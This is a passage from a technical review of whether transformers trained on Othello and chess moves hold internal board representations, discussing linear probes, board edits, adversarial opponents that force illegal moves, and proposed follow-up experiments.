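Its scores are hard to interpret, though. Two move lists that reach the same board must fill the same squares, so a network that recorded only which squares were full, not their colours, would always treat them alike. Vafa and colleagues tried to prevent this by using 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same moves in different orders. But they also tested the shorter sequences within these openings, which fill many different sets of squares. Such a network could still do well on those, which may be why the transformer scored so high from a random start.

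A model can also get a low score when the board is fully decodable from its activations. For example, after the move sequences "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5", the activations can encode the same discs but still differ because the latest moves differ. Fine-tuning on 100 examples may rely on the latest move. The low score would then show that fine-tuning can use other information more easily than the board, rather than that the model doesn't represent the board.

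Vafa and colleagues propose that their models group boards by which moves are legal next. They found that fine-tuned models gave more similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. When they fine-tuned a model to output the board, it often predicted a board with some discs wrong but exactly the same legal moves as the true board. A useful baseline would be to change the same number of randomly chosen discs on the true board and count how often the legal moves stay the same.

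This finding doesn't transfer easily to Othello-GPT. Linear probes recover 99.6% of squares from its activations, including many discs that don't affect the next move. The newly trained models were probably also weaker. Vafa and colleagues report that these models' top choices were legal about 90% of the time (although they write "nearly 100%" elsewhere), compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

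If a model plays from an incorrect board, its mistakes should be consistent with each other. For example, one misread disc should affect every move whose legality depends on it. Wolfram and Schein apply this idea to the language model GPT-4o in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*. GPT-4o made the same mistakes when they rephrased a question, but its mistakes often differed between substantially different questions that relied on the same information.

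Balogh and Jelasity have studied mistakes by game-playing models in the most detail. They call a model sound if its top choice is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample disproves soundness. They trained 24 chess models on six datasets. Three contained random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), and three contained purposeful play (500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish and 16 million human games from Lichess). For each dataset, they trained one model to predict the next token and another to predict all legal tokens with equal probability. They trained each of these with and without a joint probe, which is a linear board probe whose errors count towards the model's training loss.

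Each of the 24 models played Black against opponents that made only legal moves, to test whether the model would make an illegal one. The strongest opponent chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Each of the 1,000 games began with ten moves from the training data. This opponent forced an error in 97.2% of games against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, although 99.86% of that model's moves in ordinary test games were legal. None of the 24 models was sound, meaning that none always made legal moves.

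The two percentages conflict less than they appear to. The attacked games lasted about 52 further moves on average, so the opponent had about 26 turns. With about 30 legal moves per turn, it had nearly 800 positions to choose from. Even if errors were random and occurred at the ordinary rate of one in 700, at least one of those positions would contain an error about two thirds of the time.

Some of the errors also have little to do with pieces. The models can wrongly predict that the game is over, and this mistake accounted for successes in 50.2% of games against the random-game model, compared with 44.5% for illegal moves. For the Lichess models, predicting an early end is often a good choice, since about 70% of the human games stopped before checkmate or a forced draw, mostly by resignation. Many models, especially those trained to predict all legal tokens, also broke down abruptly once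 a game passed 150 moves, the longest they had trained on. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models lack an abstract board that works at any game length. But a model of this design learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and the later ones were never trained, so it could fail there however it represents the board.

### Better probes without better play

The joint probe made the board almost perfectly readable. In the table, "attack" is the strongest opponent's success rate, and the last column covers games that begin with 60 random moves instead of ten familiar ones.

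| Next-token model | Squares read correctly | Legal moves in test games | Attack | Attack after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 95.5% | 99.86% | 97.2% | not tested |
| Random games, joint probe | 100.0% | 99.85% | 97.6% | not tested |
| Lichess | 97.0% | 99.85% | about 39% | 86.4% |
| Lichess, joint probe | 100.0% | 99.83% | about 35% | 79.7% |

If poor encoding of the board had caused the illegal moves, better encoding should have prevented many of them. In test games it made no difference, and Balogh and Jelasity describe the benefit as negligible. Their results on unfamiliar positions are somewhat more favourable. After 60 random moves, all five opponents did worse against the Lichess model with the joint probe. The success rate of an opponent that moved at random fell from 49.5% to 34.3%. These gaps are too large to be explained by which 1,000 games were used,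 but each kind of model was trained only once, so they could reflect chance differences between training runs.

Joint training may also be a poor test of the idea, because the model can encode the correct board at the last layer in directions that don't affect its moves. Improving the board that the middle layers use might have a different effect.

Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that picks the legal move after which the probe makes the largest errors. It misled the probe but was poor at forcing illegal moves. Against the Lichess model it won about 6% of games, compared with 28.7% for an opponent that plays the legal move to which the model assigns the highest probability.

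They then checked whether the models' illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. Only 14.4% were legal on that board for the model trained on 10 million random games, and 19.3% for the Lichess model. With joint probes, the figures fell to 5.1% and 2.3%. (The paper's text describes these as the shares that are illegal on the probed board, but this contradicts both the table's caption and the argument.) In most cases, then, the probe's board correctly ruled out the illegal move that the model predicted.

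This is the most direct evidence against the claim that illegal moves come from a wrongly decoded board. It leaves several explanations open, including that the model encodes the right board but applies the rules badly. Of the seven error types Balogh and Jelasity identify, only moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece clearly point to a wrong board. Among the most common were moving a piece that could not legally move, for example because this would leave the king in check, and errors such as jumping over a piece or castling illegally. A model could make all of these even if it encoded every piece in the right place.

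Another explanation is that the probe's estimate of the board is more accurate than the model's. Researchers train the probe to predict the true board, so it learns to combine whatever evidence the activation contains, including evidence that the model's later computations don't use. The probe can therefore be right even when the model's output depends on a worse estimate. Balogh and Jelasity suggest building probes for what the model itself "knows" instead, but leave this to future work.

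The probes also used only the last layer's activations. Balogh and Jelasity found that the direction in which a small change to these activations would most improve the probe's output was almost perpendicular to the one that would most improve the move prediction, with an average cosine similarity between 0 and 0.034. They conclude that the two tasks use independent parts of the activation. But unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and positive and negative similarities would cancel in the average. Even if the board representation at the last layer were independent of the move prediction, the middle layers could still have used a board representation to compute the move.

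They also compared three sets of moves: those that are truly legal, those that are legal on the probed board, and those to which the model gives a probability of at least 1%. The moves legal on the probed board matched the truly legal moves more closely than the model's moves did, especially for next-token models with a joint probe. For models of human play, some mismatch between the model's moves and the legal moves is unavoidable. If 30 moves are legal and people only ever consider ten, an accurate model's set will include only a third of the legal moves, even if it includes no illegal ones.

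### How this fits with successful edits

In Othello, edits to the board change the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require, while Balogh and Jelasity conclude that decoded boards have no causal role in most of their chess models. The two findings come from different networks and layers and rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Model | Best board probe | Edits to the board | Continuations or mistakes |
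|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 99.6%, linear, by owner | moves fit the edited board | compression 0.98 |
| Othello, championship games | 90.6%, nonlinear, by colour | moves respond to many squares | compression 0.00 |
| Chess, Lichess (Karvonen) | 99.6%, linear, by owner | moves partly fit the edited board | not tested |
| Chess, Lichess (Balogh and Jelasity) | 97.0%, linear, by colour, last layer | not tested | attack succeeds in about 39% of games |

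For Othello-GPT trained on random games, the three kinds of evidence agree. The model trained on championship games does badly on continuations, but probes also decode its board much less accurately. In chess, neither study ran both an edit and an attack on the same model. Karvonen's edits barely worked in the last layer, the only one that Balogh and Jelasity probed. Balogh and Jelasity's opponents change the real position as well as the encoded one, so a failed attack through the probe isn't equivalent to a failed edit.

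Edits to a model's internal board can change its moves as expected even if errors in that board don't explain the few mistakes it makes without edits. This would happen if the board were nearly always right but the model occasionally misapplied the rules.

Researchers could find out how often a wrong board causes an illegal move by correcting the board in cases where a model made a mistake without any intervention. Othello-GPT makes enough mistakes for this test, since an error rate of 0.01% over the 3.8 million validation games comes to about 22,000 illegal top choices. Late positions should provide more, because Cao and colleagues found that the probability of sampling an illegal move from the model's predictions rises to 7.1% by move 58.

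For each illegal move the model predicts, researchers would decode the board from the middle layers and check whether the move is legal on that board. They would compare the result with boards that have the same number of wrong squares chosen at random, because some illegal moves would be legal on those by chance. They would then correct the misread squares in the activation and run the remaining layers. If the model no longer predicts the illegal move, but still predicts it after an equally large edit to an irrelevant square, the mistake came from the encoded board. This would also meet Harding's criterion for misrepresentation. If the decoded board was already right, or if correcting it doesn't help, the fault probably lies in how the model computes moves from the board, or in a computation that doesn't use the board.

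The same approach would help with the championship model. When two openings reach the same board but the model continues them differently, researchers could check whether its middle layers encode the same discs for both. If they do, the later layers must also be using the move history, perhaps to predict what a particular kind of player would do. If they don't, the model failed to compute the board for at least one opening, and replacing the wrong encoding with the correct one should bring the continuations closer together. In chess, the experiment would require owner labels, probes on the middle layers, and a model already subjected to Balogh and Jelasity's attacks.
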